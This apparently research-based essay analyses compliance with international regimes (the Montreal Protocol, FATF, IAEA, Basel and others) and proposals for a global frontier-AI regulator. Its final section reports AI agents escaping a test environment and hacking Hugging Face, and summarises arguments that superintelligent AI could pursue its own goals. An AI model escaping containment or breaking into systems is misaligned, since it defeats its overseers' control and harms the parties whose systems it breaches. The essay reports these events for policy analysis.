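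The third inducement was the threat of trade restrictions. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs from states outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The ban also covers products that contain the gases, such as air conditioners. The parties considered extending it to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical, though they kept the option. A state outside the treaty can escape the ban by proving that it follows the treaty's rules.

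The trade ban gave countries more reason to join as membership grew. Suppose ten countries each earn 2 a year from trading refrigerators with each of the other nine. Joining the treaty requires converting factories, which costs 6 a year. Under the ban, members and outsiders cannot trade with each other.

| Other countries already in the treaty | Earnings if it stays out | Earnings if it joins and pays for conversion | Earnings if it joins and the Fund pays |
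|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 9 | 0 | 12 | 18 |

Each country that joins means one fewer customer for the outsiders and one more for the members. A country that pays for its own conversion gains by joining only once seven others have joined. If the Fund pays, the country gains once five others have joined.

The first countries to join lose money in this example, so they need some other reason to join, such as wanting to protect the ozone layer. The drafters also made sure that no country had to go first alone, by letting the treaty take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. The countries enforcing the trade ban therefore made up a large market from the start.

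The trade ban probably mattered less to the largest developing countries, which had big home markets. China and India knew about it in 1987 but joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the other governments had agreed to create the Fund. The ban gave countries that relied more on trade a stronger reason to join. Werksman lists the prospect of losing export markets among the reasons Russia stayed in the treaty when it could not meet its obligations.

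### What the Fund costs

The Fund began with $240 million for 1991–1993. By 2023 governments had agreed to about $4.7 billion in new contributions, a modest sum for converting industries in more than 140 countries. They then approved a record $965 million for 2024–2026.

In November 2026 the parties agreed on a smaller budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Only $360 million of this is new money, less than in any three-year period since the first, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to AllAfrica's *Rwanda*.

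Donors had disputed the panel's method. At a meeting that July, the United States and Australia said that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). The large unspent balance supports their claim. But the rules on cooling gases are about to get stricter for many countries, so past spending may be a poor guide to what those countries will need.

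### When a state falls short

The parties adopted a non-compliance procedure in 1992 and revised it in 1998. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case begins when another party complains, the Secretariat raises a problem it finds in a state's data, or a state reports that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

The case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which asks for an explanation, looks for the cause and usually negotiates a plan with yearly limits. The Committee can collect information inside a country only if the government invites it. It then makes recommendations to the annual Meeting of the Parties, which decides. A state involved in the case cannot help draft the recommendations, even if it sits on the Committee.

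The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three measures the Meeting of the Parties can take: help with money, technology or data collection; a caution; and suspension of rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in controlled gases.

All this depends on self-reporting, which has improved since the early years, when only about half the parties filed complete figures. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Most non-compliance cases concern poor or small states, but the Meeting has also found the European Union and France in non-compliance.

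### Russia in the 1990s

The Soviet Union joined the treaty in 1988 as an industrial country. When it broke up, Russia inherited most of its CFC factories and had to stop making the gases by 1 January 1996. Russia stayed within the treaty's limits through 1995, mainly because its economy had collapsed.

In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine issued a joint statement that they might miss the deadline. Russia asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had signed the original treaty, and argued that the Soviet collapse was beyond its control. The first point was weak, since Russia itself had ratified the 1990 amendment that required the phase-out.

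The Committee treated the statement as a self-report, although Russia had not called it one. Russia and the Committee then failed to agree on monitoring and trade, so the December 1995 Meeting adopted a decision over Russia's objections. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to keep exporting the gases to former Soviet states that were industrial-country parties, provided that those states did not re-export them. Russia had to file yearly progress reports, and donors were to withhold aid if the Committee had unanswered questions about the reports. The Meeting did not formally extend the deadline.

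Russia used too many CFCs to qualify for aid from the Multilateral Fund, and it owed the Fund more than $54 million. Its aid came instead from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund. The GEF eventually supported 18 former communist countries, according to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009).

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25* shows that the parties found Russia in non-compliance for 1996 and kept its aid conditional. Donors later paid Russia to close its CFC production lines. The last lines stopped at the end of 2000, so Russia took almost exactly the five years it had asked for.

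People often cite this case as a success for aid over punishment, but the aid came with export limits and conditions. It is also unclear how much time the aid saved. In 1995 an adviser to the parties predicted a delay of up to four years if Russia got no money. The panel he worked for noted that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by bankrupting the companies that used CFCs, though thousands of people would lose their jobs. The aid probably did more to keep Russia cooperating and reporting than to speed up its phase-out.

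### North Korea loses its right to trade

The parties did not use their strongest measure until November 2025, when they suspended trade with North Korea in HCFCs, the gases that first replaced CFCs and damage ozone less. North Korea had agreed to a plan in 2020 but exceeded its limits, and the parties had warned it in three decisions that they might suspend trade. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, North Korea had promised to produce no HCFCs in 2023 and consume at most 33.2 tonnes, weighted by harm to the ozone layer, but it reported producing 24.8 tonnes and consuming 57.8. It gave no explanation and did not submit a new plan.

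The Fund had approved $23.4 million to help North Korea by the end of 2025, but this had not been enough. UN sanctions over the country's nuclear weapons had stopped deliveries of some of the equipment it needed to convert its factories.

The suspension could still reduce North Korea's consumption. The treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports. In 2024 North Korea consumed 51.4 tonnes and produced 21.6, so it must have imported about 30. If other countries stop selling to it, its consumption should fall by more than half, unless it produces more or smuggles the gas in.

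The evidence against North Korea came from its own reports, so it might have avoided the penalty by sending in false figures.

### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

CFC-11 was used mainly in insulating foam. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010, and governments reported almost none. Old buildings and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly.

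Scientists can check this without entering a factory. About 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere breaks down each year. Suppose, in round numbers, that the air holds 5 million tonnes, of which 100,000 break down in a year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes, new emissions must have been 55,000. If the total falls by only 32,000 tonnes in a later year, emissions must have risen to about 68,000.

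In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* a rise of that size. It estimated that annual emissions had grown by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012. Changes in the upper atmosphere could have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase. The pattern of the measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

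A second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, narrowed down the source in 2019. It used wind patterns to trace spikes in CFC-11 recorded at monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which are often downwind of China. Emissions from eastern China had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase of 7,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 3,000, accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

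Undercover campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The treaty's expert panel also investigated and judged new production for foam to be the most likely explanation (TEAP, 2019).

China's government inspected more than a thousand firms in 2018, shut down illegal production sites and tightened supervision of factories that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a Chinese court sent the head of one company to prison. But the government said the illegal production it had found was far too small to explain the measurements.

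Emissions from eastern China then fell quickly, to about 5,000 tonnes by 2019. Global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. The parties never formally found China in non-compliance, so it reduced its emissions without a penalty under the treaty. The most likely reasons are the publicity and the crackdown that followed, since emissions fell so soon afterwards.

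The treaty's own procedures had missed all of this. The treaty has no inspectors, and the reported data showed nothing wrong. Scientists who had been measuring the air for decades for research discovered the rise more than five years after it began. They could locate the Chinese emissions because two stations happened to be nearby. Large parts of the world have no such stations nearby, and nobody has established where the rest of the extra CFC-11 came from.

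### The Kigali Amendment in 2026

Manufacturers replaced many ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too. Industrial countries must reduce them by 85 percent by 2036, most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045, and a last group, which includes India and the Gulf states, by 85 percent by 2047. That group's first limits apply from 2028.

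By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to AllAfrica. Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine were among those that had not. The parties will ban trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033, which gives the remaining countries a reason to join. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The first countries to breach their HFC limits were Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia, all small users.

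HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, is a much larger problem. Countries must destroy it as far as practicable. Atmospheric measurements imply that emissions are 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year higher than expected from industry data. Over a century, that much HFC-23 warms the climate about as much as 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Eastern and northern China may account for 20 to 50 percent of the gap, according to the American environmental group NRDC.

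The parties have handled this case more timidly than the CFC-11 one. In 2025 one delegation wanted to ask the experts for more detail on eastern China, but others objected and the final decision named no region. In November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They also failed to agree on new monitoring stations for regions that lack them, because of a dispute over how host countries would run the stations.

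### A model for other fields?

The Montreal Protocol has a very good record, and admirers often call it the most successful environmental treaty and recommend it as a model. But the problem it addressed was unusually manageable. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments could regulate those companies instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners. The early cuts were also cheap for many countries, which could stop using CFCs in spray cans, as the United States had mostly done in 1978.

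American producers also changed sides, and in 1986 they came out in favour of international limits. They expected regulation at home anyway and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules, and the largest could hope to sell the replacements. Banks and shipowners rarely have such a motive to support stricter rules.

The treaty helped create these conditions. Some uses had no good substitutes in 1987, and firm deadlines gave companies a reason to develop them. The parties then tightened the rules as substitutes became available. Both the managerial and the enforcement schools can cite the treaty as evidence, since the parties combined aid and patience with a trade ban.

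Nitrous oxide, an ozone-depleting gas that the parties have not controlled, is a good test of how far the protocol's model extends. Much of it comes from fertilised soil on millions of farms, and farmers have no simple substitute for fertiliser. At a meeting in July 2026, Lesotho called it the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls and asked only for more scientific and technical information about it. Lesotho withdrew the proposal before the meeting ended.

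## Whether influence weakens with distance from the core members

Influence weakens with some kinds of distance from the core members, but it is often weak among the core members too. Taiwan cannot join the IMO, yet its ships have one of the best inspection records in Asian ports. North Korea joined the Montreal Protocol but exceeded its limits. The United States helped found the Basel Committee and had still not adopted the committee's final capital rules in December 2026.

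The table shows who has the worst record under each body and which sense of distance best explains it. The last column rates the evidence for that explanation.

| Body | Who complies least | Best explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | North Korea, Iran | Political alignment | Moderate: detailed records, few cases |
| OPCW | Syria under Assad | Political alignment | Weak: one well-documented case |
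| ICAO | Many governments in Western and Central Africa | Administrative capacity | Strong for procedures, weak for crashes |
| IMO | Registries such as Cameroon's; tankers under false flags | Market dependence for the tankers, unclear for the registries | Moderate: many inspections, but inspectors choose the ships |
| FATF | North Korea, Iran, Haiti | Market dependence; capacity in Haiti | Moderate: many ratings, partly based on opinion |
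| Basel Committee | Among members, the United States and the EU | None, since both are core members | Moderate: clear record for members, none for outsiders |
| Montreal Protocol | North Korea | Political alignment and capacity | Weak: one case, based on its own reports |

### Membership

A country's absence from a regulatory body matters little when the regulated activity has to cross borders. Ships must enter foreign ports and banks must settle dollar payments, so port inspectors and New York banks can apply international rules to companies whose governments never agreed to them. Plutonium production can stay within one country, so other countries have no similar chance to enforce the rules. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors cannot enter their weapons plants.

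Even in finance, pressure on outsiders has limits. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2024) describes the results of the FATF's first lists as mixed, with some targets complying, some complying partly and some not at all.

Joining a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance either. *Justice Lost*, a cross-national study of two human rights treaties, found that repressive governments often sign them, and that signing mostly had no effect on the worst abusers even many years later. Most human rights treaties have no inspections, so the finding shows the effect of membership alone. Syria also had inspectors after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Assad's forces still used chemical weapons.

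### Market dependence

The cases, such as Mexico's quick aviation reforms and the tankers that avoid strict ports, mostly support the idea that core members have more influence over those who depend more on their markets. Core members use the same pressure on one another. In the 1980s the United States and Britain agreed on bank capital rules, then used the size of their markets to press France, Germany and Japan to join. *Three Pathways to Global Standards* (2015) calls this a famous use of the strategy, and it led to the 1988 Basel Accord.

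A statistical test gives less support. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, converted the FATF's ratings into scores from 1 to 4 for 187 jurisdictions in one round of evaluations and 194 in the next. They found no significant link between a country's score and its trade as a share of GDP. But trade share is a crude measure of dependence, because it does not show whether a country trades with the United States or China, or how badly its banks need dollars. Nearly every country needs some access to dollars, so dependence may also vary too little for the test to detect an effect.

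Two further points limit what dependence can explain. States with market power can use it against a body as easily as for it, as the United States did against the IMO before its climate vote. Leverage also runs out, and the core has few financial threats left against North Korea and Iran, which have already lost access to most foreign banks. It can gain more by offering to lift sanctions, as it did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

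### Political alignment

*Who Is Punished?* (Donno 2010) offers evidence on whether core members spare their allies. It studied how regional organisations responded to rigged elections in Latin America and the former communist countries, and found that they were less likely to act against countries of high geopolitical importance. The organisations were more likely to act when election observers had been present, which suggests that public evidence makes it harder for governments to ignore violations. OPCW members likewise suspended Syria's rights only after investigators had identified its air force as the attacker.

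The most detailed accusation of bias in a technical body concerns the FATF. Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, ranked the 106 jurisdictions that had received an evaluation in the FATF's fourth round, once for their laws and once for how effectively they applied them. A rank of 1 is best. These are the median ranks of some of the groups:

| Group | Laws | Effectiveness |
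|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 79 | 9.5 |
| Seven founding FATF members in Western Europe | 15 | 8 |
| Five small European islands and territories | 21 | 55 |
| Eight richer majority-black islands, mostly Caribbean | 60 | 74 |
| Fifteen low-income majority-black countries | 80 | 90 |

The United States ranked 77th for its laws and 4th for effectiveness, while Vanuatu ranked 9th and 102nd. Littrell then compared 61 majority-white and majority-black countries, allowing for the size of the economy, income per person, the quality of the laws and whether the country was a small island. Majority-black countries still ranked 22 places lower on effectiveness than the other factors predicted. The two groups did not differ significantly on laws, where assessors have detailed criteria to follow.

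Favouritism would produce this pattern, because effectiveness ratings depend more on the assessors' opinions. But the comparison leaves out the quality of the police and courts, which the ratings are supposed to measure. If that quality differs between the groups, the gap could be fair. Littrell concedes that fitting so many variables to 61 cases invites a charge of "data torture". He also worked for the central bank of The Bahamas, a small island state with an interest in the answer.

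The FATF has grey-listed at least one of its own members, Iceland, which left the list in 2020. When the FATF listed Malta in 2021, the financial-crime researcher Tom Keatinge said that members had never named one of their own, according to BusinessNow.mt, but Iceland's listing shows that this complaint goes too far.

A government needs friends with a vote to protect it, but they need not be Western. Russia's friends kept it off the FATF's black list, and Russia's vetoes at the Security Council shielded Syria.

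Rivals of the core members are most defiant over weapons and war, and often more flexible on commercial matters. Russia, for example, still hosts the database of Asia's port inspectors, and it paid foreign owners for many of the aircraft its airlines had kept.

### Administrative capacity

Wealth predicts FATF scores better than trade does. Fracassi and colleagues found that doubling a country's income per person was associated with a score 0.16 to 0.27 points higher, and doubling its population with a score 0.05 to 0.15 points higher. They suggest that supervisory systems have large fixed costs, which small or poor countries struggle to meet. ICAO's audits fit this explanation, since African governments do much better at writing aviation laws than at fixing safety problems.

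EU law offers a good test of how capacity affects compliance, because all members face the same rules and enforcers. In *Obstinate and Inefficient*, Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) analysed more than 6,300 violations of it. Britain and Italy had similar political power in the EU, but Britain had a far more efficient bureaucracy and complied much better. *Mind the Gap* (2015) found that countries with more effective bureaucracies also complied better with the main UN treaty on civil and political rights.

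Inability is only part of the explanation. According to Fracassi and colleagues, countries' scores for their laws rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after a FATF evaluation, but by only 0.07 in the roughly seven years before the next one. Scores therefore rose at least 11 times as fast while the FATF was monitoring them. A shortage of trained officials would not disappear for three years and then return, so many governments could evidently have done more if they had wanted to. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because follow-up reviews concentrate on known faults and so are more likely to record improvement than decline.

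*The Will and the Way*, a study of human rights, found that improvement required both a capable bureaucracy and a government that had shown it was willing, for example by letting individuals complain to UN committees. The same probably holds for technical rules. Côte d'Ivoire now scores above the European average in its aviation audit and has left the FATF's grey list, so a country does not have to be rich to satisfy aviation auditors or the FATF.

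### Agreement among the great powers

The four senses of distance all describe the state that has to obey, but Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, argues that outcomes depend mainly on the states that make the rules. His book *All Politics Is Global*, which he summarises in a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, defines power by the size of a government's home market. By that measure, the leading powers in 2007 were the United States and the EU. Drezner calls agreement among such powers "necessary and sufficient" for effective global rules.

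The core members agree on a standard if each gains more from coordination than it loses by changing its domestic rules, and smaller states then follow. The losses are greatest in old or immobile industries, where people cannot easily move to other work and therefore lobby harder against change.

Drezner tests this on four subjects:

- **Internet governance.** The United States and the EU agreed on technical matters and left private organisations to run them. They did not agree on privacy or free speech, and governments enforced their own rules.
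- **Financial standards.** After the crises of the 1990s, both wanted stricter rules. Developing countries faced high costs, so the great powers wrote the rules in small clubs where those countries had little say.
- **Genetically modified food.** Farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups had too much at stake for either side to give way. The result was two rival standards, and other countries split between them.
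- **Patents on medicines.** Campaigners won a public health exception in 2001, which seems to contradict the theory. Drezner replies that the United States and the EU later narrowed it, partly through American trade deals with individual countries.

Recent events support the claim that agreement is necessary. Without agreement, the IMO has not adopted its climate rules, delays to the last Basel rules have spread from the United States to Britain and the EU, and the Security Council has been unable to monitor its restored sanctions on Iran.

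The evidence that agreement is sufficient is much weaker. All five permanent members voted for sanctions on North Korea, but it kept its nuclear weapons. Governments can also agree on a standard and then fail to apply it to their own companies. The great powers agreed on checks of company ownership, yet firms in rich countries applied them less often than firms in tax havens.

The political scientist Ann Florini, writing in Cato Unbound, said that Drezner "badly overstates his case" by leaving almost no role for companies, campaigners and smaller states. The discovery of illegal CFC-11 supports Florini, since scientists and undercover campaigners exposed what governments had missed. The FATF's dependence on private banks fits Drezner better, because banks fear American fines. Florini also said that Drezner had neglected the rise of Asia. Drezner answered in *Transnational Activists, Democracy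 Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (Cato Unbound, 2007) that Asia's rise would create more great powers and make agreement harder. The dispute over Iran is an example of this difficulty.

### Weakest at the centre?

If the great powers both make and enforce the rules, nobody may be able to enforce the rules against them. This suggests a rival hypothesis that influence is weakest on the core members and strongest on dependent states, which lie between the core and the isolated states. In the earlier model, a state caught breaking the rules loses S. For a core member, S is small because others dare not impose a penalty. For an isolated state, S is small because it has already lost most of what others could take away. For a dependent state, S is large because it has much to lose and cannot stop others from taking it.

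The best evidence for the first half of this hypothesis again comes from the EU. Power could affect compliance in either direction. A powerful state can get a law written to suit it, which makes the law easier to obey, but it can also defy the law more safely. Börzel and colleagues found that powerful members were the most likely to violate European law, while small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best.

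*Why Noncompliance* (Börzel 2021) extended the analysis to more than 13,300 violations recorded between 1978 and 2019. Italy and Greece both lacked administrative capacity, but Italy had the worse record, which Börzel attributes to its ability to afford the penalties. There was no general divide between a law-abiding northern core and a lawless periphery. The ten Central and Eastern European countries that joined in the 2000s had not written most of the rules, yet on average they complied better than older members with similarly limited power and capacity. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that influence simply weakens with distance from the core.

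These figures count only the cases the European Commission chose to pursue. In an earlier paper, Börzel (2001) warned that no data measure the true level of non-compliance in the EU. If the Commission is reluctant to confront powerful governments, their real record is worse than it looks, which would strengthen the finding.

Studies of suspension also suggest that power protects states from punishment. Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) examined how international organisations responded to political backsliding by their members from 1980 to 2007, and found that they were more likely to suspend less powerful states, on which they depended less. According to an article in The Monkey Cage (2014), a political science blog, states of middling power are the most likely to be suspended, because organisations need strong states' money and weak states may be unable to change their behaviour after punishment.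 This pattern fits the rival hypothesis more closely, but the two accounts differ on the weakest states, and both concern political offences such as coups rather than breaches of technical rules.

Powerful states may also use exit as a bargaining tool. UNU-CPR, a United Nations research centre, lists this among the findings of Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who studied a century of withdrawals and suspensions across 534 organisations and 198 states.

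Evidence from the seven bodies partly supports the rival hypothesis. The United States and Russia missed the final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons and faced no penalty. The EU kept its discount on small-business loans after the Basel Committee gave it a bad grade. In Littrell's data, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand ranked 58 places lower on money-laundering laws than their size and wealth would predict. But the founding FATF members in Western Europe ranked near the top, and rich countries had to give up CFCs years before poor ones. Core members tend to break rules that would be burdensome to them and follow those that match what they already do or want.

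Dominant states may also obey even a very burdensome rule because they benefit from a stable and predictable order and want to maintain it. Gustafsson calls this motive system value. It helps explain why the United States paid the largest share of the OPCW's budget for so long. The country's late payments in 2026 suggest that the motive can weaken.

Mexico, Thailand and South Africa fit the second half of the hypothesis, about states in between, well. All three depended on foreign markets, had enough officials to carry out reforms and could not block the penalty, and all three made substantial changes. But they are only a few cases, and no study of the seven bodies has tested whether influence peaks in the middle.

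### Problems with the comparison

States choose which bodies to join, and they may consider their future conduct when they do. Powell and Staton's *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* argues that if governments decide together whether to ratify a treaty and whether to obey it, researchers should analyse the two decisions together. Otherwise, a comparison of members and non-members will credit the treaty with differences that already existed. Raustiala notes that many parties to the NPT were not developing nuclear weapons anyway, so the treaty requires them only to continue as they were. The FATF scores, by contrast, leave out blacklisted countries such as North Korea and Iran, where the FATF has had the least success.

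A second problem is that core members write rules that suit them. Suppose a core state already does 90 percent of what a new rule requires and rises to 92, while a distant state goes from 40 to 60. The core state still complies better, but the rule changed the distant state ten times as much. Something like this may have happened with anti-money-laundering rules. Fracassi and colleagues found that countries' scores for their laws rose over time and moved closer together, which implies that those with the weakest laws gained the most. This is partly because a country near the top of a four-point scale has little room to improve.

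The hardest problem is that researchers can count laws more easily than they can observe conduct. Fracassi and colleagues compared countries under FATF evaluation with similar countries that were not. The evaluated countries detected 31 percent more money-laundering cases but showed no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud over four years. The crime data are poor, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed. Littrell's rankings also depend on what is measured. Vanuatu ranks far above the United States on laws alone, which makes distance from the core look like an advantage. The United States ranks higher on effectiveness, but the effectiveness ratings are the most open to bias.

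## Proposals for a global frontier-AI regulator

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported similar break-ins by their models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

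The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get expert help. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

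The call commits nobody to much. The signatories address their demand for mandatory testing to companies, but only a government can make a test mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call does not create an agency, thresholds or a testing regime, so governments would still have to negotiate all of these. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but "enable verification" could mean anything from sharing test results to inspecting data centres.

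Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries signed the call at launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

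Two of the absent governments took steps toward international cooperation on AI in November. Britain and Norway agreed to deepen cooperation on AI, including its international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). France launched the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that six governments and ten companies backed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

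The Paris promises are voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, said that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate a global agreement (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Researchers have already published several detailed designs that drafters could start from.

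### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether its regulation met an international minimum standard. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, resembles ICAO's audits of aviation authorities. It covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services.

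The certificate would be valuable because countries without it would face trade restrictions. Participating governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. For example, a carmaker that designed its cars with software from an uncertified country might be unable to sell them in any participating market. It would have a strong reason to switch to software from a certified country, and the uncertified country would lose a customer.

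A government might skip the import ban because its own firms would bear the cost while other countries got most of the benefit. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that, after some lead time, certification should require a country to write the ban into its own law. A government that stopped enforcing the ban would then risk losing access to the other members' markets. States normally have to cooperate to punish a violator, but under this rule the punishment would follow unless they cooperated to prevent it.

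The design is also meant to reassure governments that might hesitate to join. National regulators would do the monitoring, so countries with advanced AI companies could keep foreign inspectors out of those companies. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor firms on their behalf. If a broad agreement proved too slow, a small group of states could start without the rest.

In a December 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Trager argues for a similar body that needs no treaty. A summit or ministerial declaration would create it, as a G7 declaration created the FATF. Members would agree on standards and write them into national law. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks and require outside safety evaluations. They might also allow AI systems to develop their own successors only if the process were strictly supervised and someone could stop it.

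The body would certify countries that met the standards, list those that did not, and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries. The Netherlands could withhold its machines for printing advanced chips, South Korea its memory systems, and Japan and Taiwan their chipmaking materials.

Trager says it would be easy to verify that a government had adopted the standards, because laws are public. For example, no on-site inspection would be needed to find out whether the United States required companies to report AI incidents. This would verify only that the law exists, and the aviation and money-laundering evaluations both found that governments are better at passing laws than at applying them. Trager's proposal partly addresses this problem, because the body could also collect data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers and, by agreement, from the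 developers themselves.

### An inspecting agency

The International AI Agency proposed by Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would also monitor national regulation, but it would eventually inspect data centres. Like the IAEA, it would have two jobs, spreading the technology's benefits and checking that countries follow safeguards. Belfield would build it up in five phases:

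1. Run the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. Develop the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models.
3. Develop safeguards through the AI summits.
4. Begin to monitor compliance with the safeguards.
5. Try out audits and inspections of data centres.

National regulation would come first, to prepare for a global regulator. At first, a company would only have to notify its government before training a frontier model. Later it might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval, as a company does before launching a rocket. Belfield would apply these rules based on the amount of compute used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Capability would be a more direct measure, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

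A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would pressure governments to take part. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity number in a registry, and auditors would check chips at random to confirm that they were where they should be.

Belfield thinks chips could be easier to control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies make them. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The regulators would also have only five to ten large AI companies to watch. But the plan assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on more compute. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training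 over many sites.

The plan's political basis has already weakened. When Belfield wrote, frontier regulation in the United States depended largely on an executive order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. According to a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, the American safety institute, which the first two phases would probably need, has since shifted from safety towards national security and strategic competition.

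### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments stop frontier development rather than regulate it. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues expect that such a system, if built with present methods, would pursue its own goals and could cause human extinction. The halt would last until researchers knew how to prevent this, possibly for decades.

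Scher and colleagues disagree with the other designs mainly about whether anyone could write an adequate safety standard. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence with human values. If they are right, a country could earn its certificate and still let a company build something catastrophic. The halt they propose would sacrifice decades of medical and scientific progress for little benefit if they are wrong.

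An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach the lower limit in less than three hours and the upper limit in about twelve days, but they would need more than three years to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶. Enforcing the treaty would therefore require tracking far smaller groups of chips than enforcing Belfield's threshold would.

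The limit is also lower than the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute each year. For the same reason, they would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

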